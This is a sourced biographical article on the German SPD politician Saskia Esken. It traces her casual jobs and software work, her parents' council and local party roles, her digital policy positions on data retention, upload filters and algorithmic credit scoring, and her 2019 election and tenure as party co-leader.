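# Saskia Esken: from software developer to co-leader of Germany's SPD

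## What did Esken do before she entered parliament?

Saskia Esken (born 1961) is a German politician in the Social Democratic Party (SPD), the country's main centre-left party and its oldest. She has sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, since 2013. From December 2019 to June 2025 she co-led the SPD, first with Norbert Walter-Borjans and then with Lars Klingbeil. She entered parliament fairly late, at 52, after an unfinished degree, several casual jobs, a few years as a software developer and almost two decades of mostly voluntary work in parents' councils and local politics.

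Her seat depends on a feature of German federal elections that lets candidates enter parliament despite losing in their constituency. Each voter has two votes, one for a local constituency candidate and one for a party. The second votes determine how many seats each party receives and how many of those go to each of the sixteen states. Within a state, the party's constituency winners take their seats first. The remaining seats go to candidates on the party's state list, in the order the party ranked them before the election.

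Esken has relied on this rule. In 2021 she came second in Calw, a constituency in the northern Black Forest, with 17.2% of the first votes, behind Klaus Mack of the conservative CDU. In February 2025 she came third there with 12.89%, behind the CDU candidate with 39.04% and the candidate of the far-right AfD with 24.21%. The SPD took 16.4% nationally in 2025, which DW, Germany's international broadcaster, called its worst result since the end of the nineteenth century. Esken kept her seat both times because she was first on the SPD's list in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg. A politician in a constituency like Calw depends more on her reputation within the party than on the local result, and Esken began building hers in a small-town branch.

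### University, casual jobs and software

Both of Esken's parents belonged to the SPD. In *Vorstellung Saskia Esken als Bewerberin für die Bundestagswahlkandidatur 2009*, her 2008 application to become the party's candidate in her constituency, she recalled growing up in deep admiration of Willy Brandt, the SPD chancellor from 1969 to 1974. As a young woman she spent many weekends at demonstrations against nuclear power, against the far right and for peace. In a short CV from 2008, she wrote that she started in politics at 13, in the pupils' council at school. From 14 she helped at a politically minded youth house in Weil der Stadt, a small town west of Stuttgart.

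She finished school there in 1981 and was the first in her family to go to university. She took German studies and political science at the University of Stuttgart but left after four semesters without a degree. She called this "some semesters" in the CV and added that she had "unfortunately" broken off the politics course.

Esken then did casual work. By her own account, she toured southern Germany as a street musician with a guitar and slept in her car. She waited tables in pubs, delivered parcels, worked as a production assistant, and was a driver and typist at the university where she had studied. The dates of these jobs are unclear. If she enrolled straight from school, her four semesters ended in about 1983, which leaves seven or eight years for these jobs and the training that followed.

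Esken's 2008 CV mentions none of these jobs and lists the computing course directly after the abandoned degree. By the time she led the party, the jobs had become part of her public image. Bloomberg's December 2019 profile, *The Former Parcel Courier Who Could Bring Down Angela Merkel*, says she went out of her way to stress her working-class background as proof that the SPD was returning to its roots. She told delegates at a party convention that she had not forgotten where she came from.

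Esken took the computing course at the Akademie für Datenverarbeitung, a data-processing academy in Böblingen, near Stuttgart. She left as a *staatlich geprüfte Informatikerin*, or state-certified computer scientist. The title is a professional qualification rather than a university degree, and it requires completing a course at a vocational college and passing an examination under state rules.

The Bundestag's biography of Esken from her first term dated the qualification to 1990, but later versions date it to 1991. Her own 2008 CV gave no year. She worked as a developer until her first child was born in 1994 and then gave up paid employment, so her software career lasted roughly three or four years, depending on which year is correct.

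There seems to be no reliable public account of what she programmed in that time, or for whom. About this work, the Bloomberg profile says only that she turned to programming after working as a chauffeur and barwoman, without naming an employer or product. The 2008 CV lists the training but no software job. There is no particular reason to doubt that she worked as a developer, but there is too little evidence to claim that she specialised in anything, such as data protection or security, before she took up those subjects as a politician.

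### Parents' councils and the local party

Esken had joined the SPD in 1990, at about the time she qualified, through the branch in Bad Liebenzell, a small town in the district of Calw. According to the CV, she supported asylum seekers in the town, served on the branch's board, helped in election campaigns and stood for the town and district councils. When her children were small, she turned to representing parents at their forest kindergarten, which an association ran. She then did the same at their primary school and later at the Hermann Hesse-Gymnasium in Calw, a secondary school that prepares pupils for university, where she became chair of the parents' council in 2006.

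Such councils have a legal basis in Baden-Württemberg. According to QUA-LiS NRW (2018), the school-support agency of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state's school law provides for elected parents in each class and school, a joint council in each school district, and a state parents' council, the Landeselternbeirat. Because Germany's states run the schools, the state council deals with the ministry that makes school policy. Its members do something close to political work without needing to belong to a party or hold a paid post.

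Her party career advanced at the same time. Esken joined the Bad Liebenzell town council in 2007, probably as a replacement for a member who had left, since Baden-Württemberg held its local elections in 2004 and 2009. She chaired the local SPD branch from February 2008 until 2015. In March 2008 she founded the "Kommunale Werkstatt", a forum in which residents could help plan the town's development. In July she joined the board of the district party, where she was responsible for political education, and in the autumn she set up a working group that brought together the parents' councils of the district's public schools.

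### The 2008 application

In the middle of that busy year, Esken first tried to enter the Bundestag. She wrote that she would have been quite content to wait until 2013, but Renate Gradistanac, the sitting SPD member for the area, had announced that she would leave parliament. Several people then approached Esken, and she decided to apply for the 2009 candidacy. She explained that she could aim higher than before because her husband, after many years of intensive work, was ready to do more at home.

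She introduced herself to the party as a "Hausfrau und Mutter" (housewife and mother), putting the phrase in quotation marks herself. She used it to mean a woman whose commitments were all voluntary, and complained that people quickly reduce such women to the subjects of family, children, the elderly and, at most, education. She argued that these so-called soft issues help decide how attractive a place is to live and do business in, and that a seat on the relevant Bundestag committees would give her an influence over them that volunteers do not have.

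The application has three themes, and education comes first. Esken cited the OECD, the international organisation that compares school systems, for the finding that German schools distribute opportunity according to social origin. She called this deeply unjust and said the economy could not afford to waste the potential of so many young people. She mainly criticised early selection. Most German states sort children into different types of secondary school after the fourth year, which in her view brands the weaker ones as failures at barely ten years old. To the objection that schools are a matter for the states and a federal politician can do little about them, she replied that fairness in education was a federal concern too, because a good education must not depend solely on the ideology of a state government or the health of its budget.

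She made a moral case for protecting the climate, arguing that respect for creation obliges people to leave their children an intact environment. Her economic case was that fossil fuels are finite, as prices already showed, and that the costs of unchecked climate change are incalculable. She described energy and environmental technology as a splendid growth market and wanted Germany to pass modern technology on to developing countries. She also defended the phase-out of nuclear power, which an earlier SPD-led government had negotiated with the energy companies, against a new round of advertising that presented nuclear electricity as clean and climate-friendly.

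The third theme was "good pay for good work". Esken asked for a minimum wage when Germany had no general statutory one. She also wanted training throughout working life, so that employees would keep their value on the labour market, and publicly funded jobs for people with no prospect of an ordinary job. Eleven years later, Bloomberg listed raising the minimum wage to 12 euros an hour among her main demands as party leader.

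Esken did not mention software, data, the internet or digital policy in her application. The nearest she came was the passage on exporting modern technology. This is a little surprising, because a computing qualification would have helped her answer the stereotype she was complaining about. Perhaps the trade seemed too distant to count after fourteen years away. The omission suggests that in 2008 Esken did not think of herself as a digital politician, or did not expect the members in Calw to want one.

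The district party's website also listed Esther Peylo as seeking the nomination, apparently in the same contest. It is unclear who won it, but Esken did not enter the Bundestag in 2009.

### District chair and the state parents' council

Over the next four years she moved up in both of her fields. In 2010 she became chair of the SPD in the Calw district, a post she held for ten years, and by the spring of 2013 she was also the party's Bundestag candidate. *Esken begrüßt kommunales Bürgerrecht für 16-Jährige*, a press release SPD Kreis Calw published that April, reports her response to a new state law. The SPD and the Greens in the state parliament had just lowered the voting age for local elections to 16 and opened local petitions, referendums and citizens' assemblies to the same age group. Esken welcomed the change, saying that young people need a part in democratic decisions if politics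 is to interest them. The district party used the occasion to try to draw them into local politics under the slogan "Misch Dich ein" ("get involved").

Meanwhile she had reached the top level of the parents' councils, serving as deputy chair of the state parents' council from 2012 to 2014. She still held the post when she took her seat in the Bundestag in September 2013. In 2019, according to Bloomberg, she described her leadership experience as limited to having been the council's number two. The remark drew attention to the council just as she was taking over the SPD, but it was modest, since she had by then led a district party for nine years.

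In December 2019, about a week after Esken was elected party leader, the ARD current-affairs programme *Kontraste* reported that the council's then newly formed board had dismissed its office manager after her email account was searched without her consent. The programme sent Esken a long list of questions, and the SPD replied that it would not comment on employment law. The allegation concerns a decision by the whole board, and Esken's position as deputy chair does not by itself establish who ordered the search or what part she played in the dismissal.

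## What did she work on as a digital policy specialist, 2013 to 2019?

Esken entered the Bundestag in the election of 22 September 2013 through the SPD's state list in Baden-Württemberg, while Hans-Joachim Fuchtel of the CDU won the Calw constituency. The SPD then joined a grand coalition with the conservative CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, under Chancellor Angela Merkel. The three parties were still governing together when Esken became SPD co-leader six years later. As an ordinary member of a governing party, she could influence bills while the coalition partners negotiated them, but her parliamentary group expected her to vote for the agreed version.

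Esken's main committee was the Digital Agenda Committee, which the Bundestag created in 2014 as its first permanent committee on internet and digital policy. For each bill, the Bundestag names a lead committee, which recommends that the full house pass, amend or reject it. Other committees may give an opinion. The Digital Agenda Committee usually only gave an opinion, because the legal affairs committee led on copyright and data retention and the interior committee led on IT security. Its members could question ministers and invite experts to hearings, but they could rarely change a bill on their own. Esken also sat on the education and research committee until 2017 and joined the interior committee in 2018, which gave her a more direct role in some of the decisions.

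She probably had more influence as a rapporteur, the member in charge of a subject or bill for a parliamentary group. A rapporteur follows the drafts, negotiates changes with her counterpart in the coalition and advises colleagues who have not read the details on how to vote. Esken's subjects were data protection, IT security, digital education and e-government (online public services). By early 2018 she was also the group's deputy spokesperson on digital policy. That winter she was in the working group that negotiated digital policy for the new coalition agreement, with Lars Klingbeil leading for the SPD.

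Digital education was the subject closest to her years in parents' councils, but she had little direct power over it because the states control schools. In March 2015 the coalition groups introduced a non-binding motion asking the government to strengthen digital education so as to promote media literacy and narrow the digital divide. More tangible help came in 2019 with the DigitalPakt Schule, which provided five billion euros in federal money for school networks and equipment. The constitution had to be changed first to allow this. Both measures fell within Esken's field, but it is hard to say how much she contributed to either.

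### The vote against data retention

She broke most clearly with her group over data retention, the storage of everyone's communications records for later use by the police, whether or not a person is under suspicion. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Speicherpflicht und einer Höchstspeicherfrist für Verkehrsdaten* (2015) covered "traffic data", such as the numbers of the lines involved and the time and place of a call, but not what people said. The bill required telecommunications companies to keep most of these records for ten weeks and location data for four.

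Germany's Constitutional Court had already struck down the earlier national rules in 2010, and the EU Court of Justice struck down the EU-wide requirements in 2014 because they violated fundamental rights (Königsfeld, 2015). The conservatives and liberals who governed after 2009 could not agree on a replacement. The grand coalition also argued about one for a long time, until Heiko Maas, the SPD justice minister, produced the new bill.

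Many Social Democrats objected. *Keine Vorratsdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und Europa* (2015) was a motion at an SPD convention for the parliamentary group to vote against any return of data retention. Its supporters considered blanket storage incompatible with the constitution, EU law and the basic values of social democracy. In June 2015 the convention backed the leadership's plan instead, so members who still voted No that autumn were opposing a party decision as well as a government bill.

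The Bundestag voted on 16 October. The roll call, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2015), has Esken in the No column. The groups divided as follows:

| Group | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CDU/CSU | 275 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| SPD | 129 | 43 | 7 | 14 |
| The Left | 0 | 52 | 0 | 12 |
| Greens | 0 | 53 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 404 | 148 | 7 | 71 |

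Almost a quarter of the SPD members who took part voted No, including Esken, her later co-leader Klingbeil, and Jens Zimmermann, who later became the group's digital policy spokesman. Katarina Barley, a future justice minister, and Ulrich Kelber, a future federal data protection commissioner, voted Yes. The CDU and CSU held 310 of the 630 seats, so they could not pass the law alone if every other member opposed it. To stop it, the dissenters would have had to win over most of their SPD colleagues.

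The courts later did much of what the dissenters had wanted. In June 2017, days before companies had to begin storing the data, the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, announced that it would not enforce the requirement because a court had ruled against it. In September 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that the German rules violated EU law. Esken's vote alone does not show whether she had expected the courts to rule this way or objected mainly on political grounds.

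### Upload filters and Article 13

The SPD was on both sides of the dispute over the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 13, later renumbered Article 17, made platforms such as YouTube liable for copyright infringements in what their users upload. To escape liability, a platform would have to seek licences and make serious efforts to keep out works that rights holders had identified. Critics expected this to force platforms to use upload filters, which compare each new file with a database of protected works and block matches. A filter can recognise a piece of music fairly easily, but it has much more trouble telling whether someone is quoting or parodying it lawfully.

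In their 2018 agreement, the coalition parties had called mandatory use of such filters disproportionate. Barley, by then justice minister, nevertheless approved the compromise on the directive for the German government in early 2019. A few weeks later the government conceded that filtering was likely. Wieduwilt (2019), in *Bundesregierung rechnet mit Einsatz von Uploadfiltern*, quoted an answer from Christian Lange, an SPD state secretary in Barley's ministry, who expected platforms handling large amounts of data to need algorithms for purely practical reasons. Lange did not rule out manual checks, but users were uploading several hundred hours of material to YouTube every minute, too much for anyone to check by hand.

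Esken opposed Article 13. Wieduwilt reports that when the radio station Deutschlandfunk asked her about Barley's approval, she attributed it to the chancellor's *Richtlinienkompetenz*, the constitutional power to set the guidelines of government policy. This put the responsibility on Merkel and implied that Barley had carried out a decision she disliked. Barley gave a similar account and said she had fought the filters inside the government. The explanation is plausible, since a German minister in the EU Council votes for the whole cabinet, but it was also convenient because Barley was running for the SPD in the European election that May. The coalition agreement would have given her a good argument for refusing.

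Pressure on the party was growing by then. According to a Left Party motion that the Deutscher Bundestag later printed, almost 200,000 people demonstrated across the EU on 23 March, and more than five million had signed a petition against the directive. An SPD convention came out against upload filters the same day. In its own motion, the liberal opposition FDP-Fraktion (2019) pointed out that Barley had called the rule a "wrong path" after agreeing to it, and had advised the European Parliament to pass the reform without it.

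SPD digital policy spokespeople from the Bundestag, the state parliaments and the European Parliament took the same position two days after the convention. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Ja zu einem starken Urheberrecht, Nein zu Uploadfiltern* (2019), Zimmermann presented their plan to delete Article 13 and keep the rest of the directive. They wanted platforms to obtain licences for protected material and suggested a flat-rate levy to pay for what users upload. The European Parliament passed the directive on 26 March with the article still in it.

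The German government then had to vote again in the Council, and this time the SPD group supported a Yes. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion (2019) welcomed the decision on 15 April in a press release with the same title as the one from March, and Zimmermann was again among the spokespeople who issued it. The group relied on a declaration attached to the vote at Barley's insistence, in which the government promised to implement the directive without upload filters and to reopen the matter in Brussels if that proved impossible. The group now said that letting the reform fail would have been irresponsible towards artists.

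Esken's opposition in March therefore put her in line with her party's convention and its digital specialists, but at odds with the minister and the position the group adopted in April. The Bundestag did not vote on adopting the directive, which was done by the European Parliament and the Council, so there is no roll call to show her position as there is for data retention.

The promise of a filter-free law proved difficult to keep. Florian Post (2019), in *EU-Urheberrechtsreform*, was already more cautious in May. Post, an SPD member who had also voted against data retention, wanted to make filters "largely unnecessary" through licences and paid exceptions to copyright. When the coalition wrote the German law, it added pre-flagging, which lets users declare during the upload that they have the necessary rights and then requires the platform to let the file through. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion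 said this achieved the aim of avoiding "blanket" filters, a smaller claim than the one from 2019. In a letter to the coalition groups, Digitale Gesellschaft (2021), a digital rights association, cited the 2018 coalition agreement and the SPD convention's resolution against upload filters. By then, Esken co-led the SPD, one of the parties responsible for the bill.

### The essay on algorithms

Esken gave a fuller account of her thinking in early 2018, in an essay for a volume on algorithms from the Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a Berlin research centre for public-sector computing. In the subtitle of *Algorithmen*, she asked whether algorithms are something for politics to shape, and she answered yes. She thanked two members of her staff, Arash Sarkohi and Veronika Stumpf, for preparatory work. Politicians often have such help, but it makes the essay better evidence of the positions she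 was willing to endorse than of her own technical knowledge. She added expertise in June 2018, when Julia Krüger, a political scientist specialising in algorithms and AI, began working for her, according to *Julia Krüger*, a short biography on the website of the Austrian festival Elevate.

Esken began with search engines and social networks. She saw some truth in the joke that anything missing from the first page of Google's results might as well not exist. Facebook had just announced that it would show users more from their friends and less from official pages. Esken thought the main problem was that outsiders did not know how the ranking worked before or after the change, and that the debate about whether the change was sensible missed this. Outsiders could see that a company was influencing what people read and how they formed opinions, but not on what basis.

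Her second case was health insurance, where some German insurers were experimenting with discounts or bonuses for customers who handed over health data. Esken accepted that such data can be valuable to researchers and to a patient's own doctor, but argued that once many people accept the offer, a discount for the healthy gradually becomes a surcharge for everybody else. Someone with an existing illness then has to choose between paying more and disclosing information that might lead the insurer to raise the premium, cut benefits or refuse cover. She said this would end the solidarity principle, under which members of Germany's public health insurance pay according to income and receive care according to need.

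She then addressed credit scores and, more briefly, government forecasting. The Foreign Office was developing an early-warning system for crises that would combine data from weather stations, cameras, mobile phone networks and social media with reports from people on the ground. Others were trying to predict epidemics and crime. Esken saw both benefits and a risk of discrimination in such systems, and she wanted politicians to consider each field separately instead of writing one rule for all algorithms.

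Esken said that citizens and oversight bodies may demand "maximum transparency" from a public authority that uses an algorithm to help make decisions, but she did not say how transparent companies should have to be. Companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and German courts had supported them. She asked whether consumers need a legal right to see source code and whether it would help them. She also asked whether a public office should inspect algorithms or a civil society organisation could do so on the state's behalf. She added that a system like Google's search is so complex, and changes so often, that an inspector would struggle to keep up.

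The essay is strongest on data. Esken argued that the quality of an algorithm's decisions depends less on the programming than on the data and how people have structured them, so an inspection has to cover the programming, the data and their structure. Somebody chooses what to record in a dataset, where to get it and how to classify it, and a learning algorithm picks up any bias in those choices. Yet people treat datasets as neutral, even though they readily accept that a person's experience is subjective. She therefore wanted companies to disclose their datasets and independent examiners to check them for distortions. The data should be up to date, complete or at least representative, properly classified, and used in a context where they make sense.

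Esken distinguished systems that decide alone from those that a person supervises or only consults. She also asked how transparent the criteria of human decision-makers are. She wrote that an algorithm that discriminates has either been programmed to do so or has learned it from discriminatory data, "namely from reality".

Finally, Esken argued that transparency is not enough, since people may understand how a system works and still suffer from it. Lawmakers therefore also have to consider where algorithms may be used and what effects they may have. This part of her argument is rather thin, because she said that human dignity, the ban on discrimination and the solidarity principle apply to algorithms too, but did not name any use she would prohibit. Her insurance example shows why she needed to say more, since voluntary discounts could weaken solidarity without anyone formally abolishing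 it.

### The credit score and Article 22

Esken's most detailed legal argument concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA collects data on people's loans, accounts and payment problems and uses it to score how likely they are to pay. Banks, shops and telephone companies use the score to decide whether to offer someone a contract and on what terms. SCHUFA refused to publish its formula, partly arguing that people could then manipulate their scores, and only the data protection authorities had access to it. Esken welcomed OpenSchufa, a project by the campaign groups AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation that asked people to donate their credit reports so that data journalists could reconstruct the formula.

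Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The bank asks SCHUFA for her score, and a bank employee sees that it is poor and turns her down. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Where an exception allows such a decision, they can usually demand that a human being step in, give their side and contest the outcome. On Esken's reading, the woman had none of these rights, because SCHUFA's algorithm only prepared the decision and a bank employee made it, even if that employee had always followed the scores.

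SCHUFA took the same view of the law. The EU Court of Justice rejected it in December 2023, in a case that began much like this example, when a lender refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score. The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Esken had correctly identified the gap in 2018, but her statement of the law no longer holds for scores that largely determine the result. It may still hold where a lender treats the score as one factor among several. The judgment did not ban scoring, since Article 22 allows exceptions, for example where national law authorises the decision and protects the person concerned.

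Esken was also a little too pessimistic when she wrote that the GDPR merely obliges organisations to disclose that they use algorithms. For decisions under Article 22, they must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court ruled that this entitles people to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The ruling partly answers the question about companies that Esken had left open.

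The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds rules for the software itself. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance as high-risk. Developers of such systems must use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete and free of errors as possible, which is close to what Esken had asked for. People can also demand an explanation of an AI system's role in a serious decision about them, even if a human made the decision. It is debatable whether every older statistical scoring formula counts as AI under the Act. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

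Esken also hoped for an ePrivacy regulation, which she expected to control the use of metadata, such as a phone's location, and perhaps to require messaging services like WhatsApp to get consent before processing it. EU governments and the European Parliament never agreed on a text, and the Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### The inspection body and the two commissions

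Esken supported three institutions in the essay. The SPD had promised an "Algorithmen-TÜV" in its 2017 election programme, borrowing the name of the associations that inspect German cars for roadworthiness. The comparison is slightly misleading, because every car must pass inspection at regular intervals, whereas the SPD wanted authorities to examine an algorithm when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a problem, such as discrimination by an insurer's software.

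Germany has not created a general inspection body of this kind. The AI Act provides some of the same oversight by letting national authorities examine a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. But the developer of a credit-scoring system normally does the required pre-sale assessment itself, whereas a literal equivalent of the TÜV would use an outside examiner.

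The coalition parties agreed in February 2018 to set up the Data Ethics Commission. The government appointed its members that year, and they reported in October 2019. They proposed sorting algorithmic systems into five levels by the harm they could do, with no special rules for the lowest level and a ban for the highest. The proposal was a more specific version of Esken's idea that different uses need different rules, and it resembles the graded approach the EU later took in the AI Act.

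Esken had also said that she would welcome a Bundestag study commission, a temporary body of members and outside experts, on the ethics of algorithms and data. The Bundestag set one up in 2018 on the broader subject of artificial intelligence and its social, economic and ecological potential. By then, much of the discussion was about economic policy. In *Künstliche Intelligenz weitergedacht* (2018), the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the party's parliamentary group, backed the government's plan to spend three billion euros on AI by 2025 and make Germany a leading location for it. The group also asked for ethical guidelines and better retraining. Its spokespeople for education, the economy and labour issued the statement without its digital policy team.

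The study commission's 38 members worked for two years and delivered a report of just over 800 pages in October 2020, when Esken was already leading the party. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) listed the recommendations the group was pleased to have secured, which were more research on AI and the labour market and on how people and machines work together, a debate about the future of social security, and stronger rights for employees to take part in company decisions. The list did not include inspecting algorithms or checking datasets, which Esken had put at the centre of her essay.

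## How did she become SPD co-leader, and why did she leave?

Esken was still a backbencher when Andrea Nahles resigned as SPD leader in June 2019, after little more than a year in the post. About a week earlier, on 26 May, the party had come third in the European election with 15.8%. On the same day, it fell behind the CDU in the city-state of Bremen for the first time in over seventy years. After Nahles resigned, three deputy leaders ran the party until December.

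Many members blamed the decline on the grand coalition. After winning only 20.5% in 2017, the SPD had announced that it would go into opposition, but it joined Merkel again a few months later, after her talks with the Greens and the liberal FDP had failed. Two thirds of the members who voted approved the coalition. The third who had opposed it could object again in the leadership contest.

### The members' vote of 2019

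German law requires a party conference to elect the leaders, so a vote of the members could only be advisory. The SPD had not held one on its leadership since 1993. The party executive set out the rules three weeks after Nahles left, in the SPD's *Beschluss des Parteivorstandes am 24.06.2019* (2019). The executive wanted two people to share the leadership and invited pairs of equal candidates, at least one of them a woman, though individuals could apply too. Each candidacy needed the support of one state association, one regional district or five local sub-districts. If nobody won more than half the votes, the top two would go into a runoff. The executive would then propose the winners to the December conference if more than 20% of members had voted. Candidates also had to declare they would respect the result, which made it binding in practice.

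Esken and Norbert Walter-Borjans announced their candidacy on 28 August, four days before the deadline. Walter-Borjans had been finance minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, from 2010 to 2017, and had become known for buying stolen Swiss bank data to catch tax evaders. The party's association in his state nominated them, which was enough to put them on the ballot. Esken's district of Calw also nominated them, but without the state association they would have needed five such sub-districts.

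They also had the support of the Jusos, the SPD's youth organisation, and its chairman Kevin Kühnert, who had decided not to run. OSW's *New SPD leadership* (2019), an analysis from a Warsaw think tank, describes the Jusos as influential and disciplined, and says they wanted to leave the coalition as soon as possible. Most SPD members of the Bundestag preferred the rival pair of Olaf Scholz, the finance minister and vice-chancellor, and Klara Geywitz, a former member of the Brandenburg state parliament.

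The candidates toured the country for 23 regional meetings, where they gave short speeches and had a minute for each reply. According to OSW, many members found the meetings too numerous and the topics repetitive. Six pairs were left when voting began in October:

| Pair | First round | Share | Runoff | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Geywitz and Scholz | 48,473 | 22.7% | 98,246 | 45.3% |
| Esken and Walter-Borjans | 44,967 | 21.0% | 114,995 | 53.1% |
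| Kampmann and Roth | 34,793 | 16.3% | – | – |
| Scheer and Lauterbach | 31,271 | 14.6% | – | – |
| Köpping and Pistorius | 31,230 | 14.4% | – | – |
| Schwan and Stegner | 20,583 | 9.6% | – | – |
| Turnout | | 53.3% | | 54.1% |

The party announced on 30 November that Esken and Walter-Borjans had won the runoff. They had added about 70,000 votes to their first-round total, while Scholz and Geywitz had added about 50,000. The defeat was humiliating for Scholz, who was vice-chancellor, but the winners' mandate was not overwhelming. Almost half the members had not voted, and about 27% of the whole membership had voted for the winning pair.

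### What the pair promised

Esken opposed the coalition more firmly than Walter-Borjans. The Duitsland Instituut (2019), a Dutch centre for the study of Germany, described her as against it and him as ambivalent in an overview of the candidates. In a video interview that September, she called a grand coalition an emergency solution that should never be the norm.

Together they argued that the SPD should renegotiate its 2018 agreement with the conservatives and leave the government if they refused. This was milder than the position of rivals such as Nina Scheer and Karl Lauterbach, who wanted to leave at once. But according to DW's *German Finance Minister Scholz favorite to lead SPD*, only Scholz and Geywitz had said they would stay. Once the others had dropped out, members who wanted to end the coalition had an obvious choice.

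Most of the demands concerned money. The pair wanted a minimum wage of 12 euros an hour and about 50 billion euros of extra investment a year, and were prepared to borrow for it. Their willingness to borrow was an attack on Scholz's record as well as on the conservatives, since he had made the balanced budget one of his main policies. They also wanted to reopen the government's climate package for 2030, as Wettengel (2019) reported in *New SPD leaders put German government's future in doubt with climate demands*. The day after the result, Walter-Borjans also called for an end to temporary job contracts.

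The parties could revise the 2018 agreement only if both sides agreed. OSW expected the conservatives to bring their own demands, such as tax cuts, and pointed out that CDU leader Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer was too weak in her party to concede much. The CDU had already refused to renegotiate by the time the SPD counted the votes, according to DW's *Germany's Social Democrats throw coalition into doubt* (2019).

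None of these demands concerned digital policy, and there is little sign that Esken's expertise in it won the pair many votes. Journalists mentioned it mostly to explain who she was. DW's *Germany's SPD confirms new leaders, coalition doubts remain* (2019) includes a short profile describing her as a trained IT specialist, known in Berlin for committee work that helped bring Germany into the digital age. The rest of the article covers the coalition, welfare and climate policy. Bloomberg's profile led with her time as a parcel courier.

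Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, congratulated the new leaders and said he hoped for new ideas from "the digital politician Saskia Esken". He wanted the SPD to keep promoting access to digital technology for everyone, but otherwise to change course. He thought the party dwelt too much on risks, and called for looser regulation to give start-ups and medium-sized firms more freedom. Judging by Esken's 2018 essay on algorithms, he was welcoming her focus on digital policy more than her views on it. His statement is evidence that the industry expected her to matter to digital policy as leader, but not that party members had chosen her for that reason.

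### The retreat from the threat

The pair dropped their ultimatum within days of winning. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Merkel's SPD Partner Rows Back From Threat to Exit Government* (2019) quoted Walter-Borjans telling the party newspaper that they did not want a "helter-skelter exit". Under pressure from Scholz and other senior Social Democrats, the two agreed on a compromise motion for the conference. It kept the demand for a 12-euro minimum wage and called for a "massive" investment programme, but according to The Irish Times' *Germany's SPD rows back from threat to quit Merkel coalition*, it contained no threat to leave and no clear timetable.

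The conference opened in Berlin on 6 December. Delegates voted on each leader separately, giving Esken 75.9% and Walter-Borjans 89.2%. Esken told them she was still sceptical about the coalition and the motion gave it a realistic chance of continuing, "no more, no less". The roughly 600 delegates decisively rejected a proposal to leave the coalition immediately, according to *Germany's SPD shifts left but gives Merkel coalition 'a chance'* (AFP, in Business Standard, 2019). Merkel received the new leaders the following week. The conservatives never met the pair's demand to reopen the coalition agreement, and the coalition lasted until the 2021 election.

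Many people saw this as a broken promise, because the pair had said they would be ready to leave the coalition if the conservatives did not renegotiate. The conservatives did not, and the SPD stayed. DW also reported tension among delegates because the leaders had gone back on a promise to put the coalition's future to a vote. Delegates did still vote on leaving, but the leaders had no intention of recommending it. The Globalist's *German "New SPD"* (2019) described the conference in its subtitle as having no real red lines or hard deadlines.

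Others read the same events as an attempt to repair the party. More than 45% of runoff voters had preferred the pair who wanted to stay in the coalition, as had most of the SPD's members of parliament, whose support the new leaders would have needed to leave. The conference also made both Geywitz and Kühnert deputy leaders, so both sides of the contest were represented in the leadership. And the SPD had good reason to fear an early election, because it was polling at 13% or 14%, far below its 2017 result, while the Greens were at 20% or more.

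The first reading is right about what happened, and the second probably explains why. Esken and Walter-Borjans's threat to leave the government is harder to excuse, because the party's poor polling and the conservatives' refusal were both public knowledge before the runoff ended. Members who voted for them in order to leave the government had a fair complaint.

### Scholz's nomination and the 2021 election

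In August 2020, more than a year before the election, Esken and Walter-Borjans proposed Scholz as the SPD's candidate for chancellor. Commentators mocked them because they had beaten him in the members' vote nine months earlier by campaigning against his policies. OSW had concluded that losing that vote ruled him out as a future candidate for chancellor.

By then some of the disagreement had gone. In spring 2020 the government had suspended the constitutional limit on borrowing to pay for the pandemic, and Scholz, as finance minister, was spending so heavily that the party's left could hardly object. He was also far more popular with the public than either leader. Choosing him early spared the SPD an open fight, whereas the CDU and CSU argued publicly for part of April 2021 about whether Armin Laschet or Markus Söder should run.

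For a long time the decision seemed to have made no difference, and the SPD was still polling at around 15% in early summer 2021. It then rose quickly and won the September election with 25.7%, ahead of the conservatives on 24.1%. In December Scholz became chancellor, leading a coalition with the Greens and the FDP. Most of the late gain seems to have come from Scholz's popularity and the weakness of Laschet's campaign. The conservatives warned voters during the campaign that Scholz would bring Esken and Kühnert with him, which suggests they considered her a liability for the SPD. Her main contribution was probably keeping the party's left behind a candidate it had rejected. This is hard to measure, but the SPD had not been this disciplined for years.

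The new government also made two changes Esken had called for in 2019. It raised the minimum wage to 12 euros in October 2022. In January 2023 it replaced Hartz IV, the unpopular unemployment benefit system that an SPD-led government had introduced in 2005. Esken had told the 2019 party conference that the SPD would overcome it. Both changes came after the SPD won an election under Olaf Scholz, whom she had beaten for the party leadership, rather than through renegotiation with Merkel.

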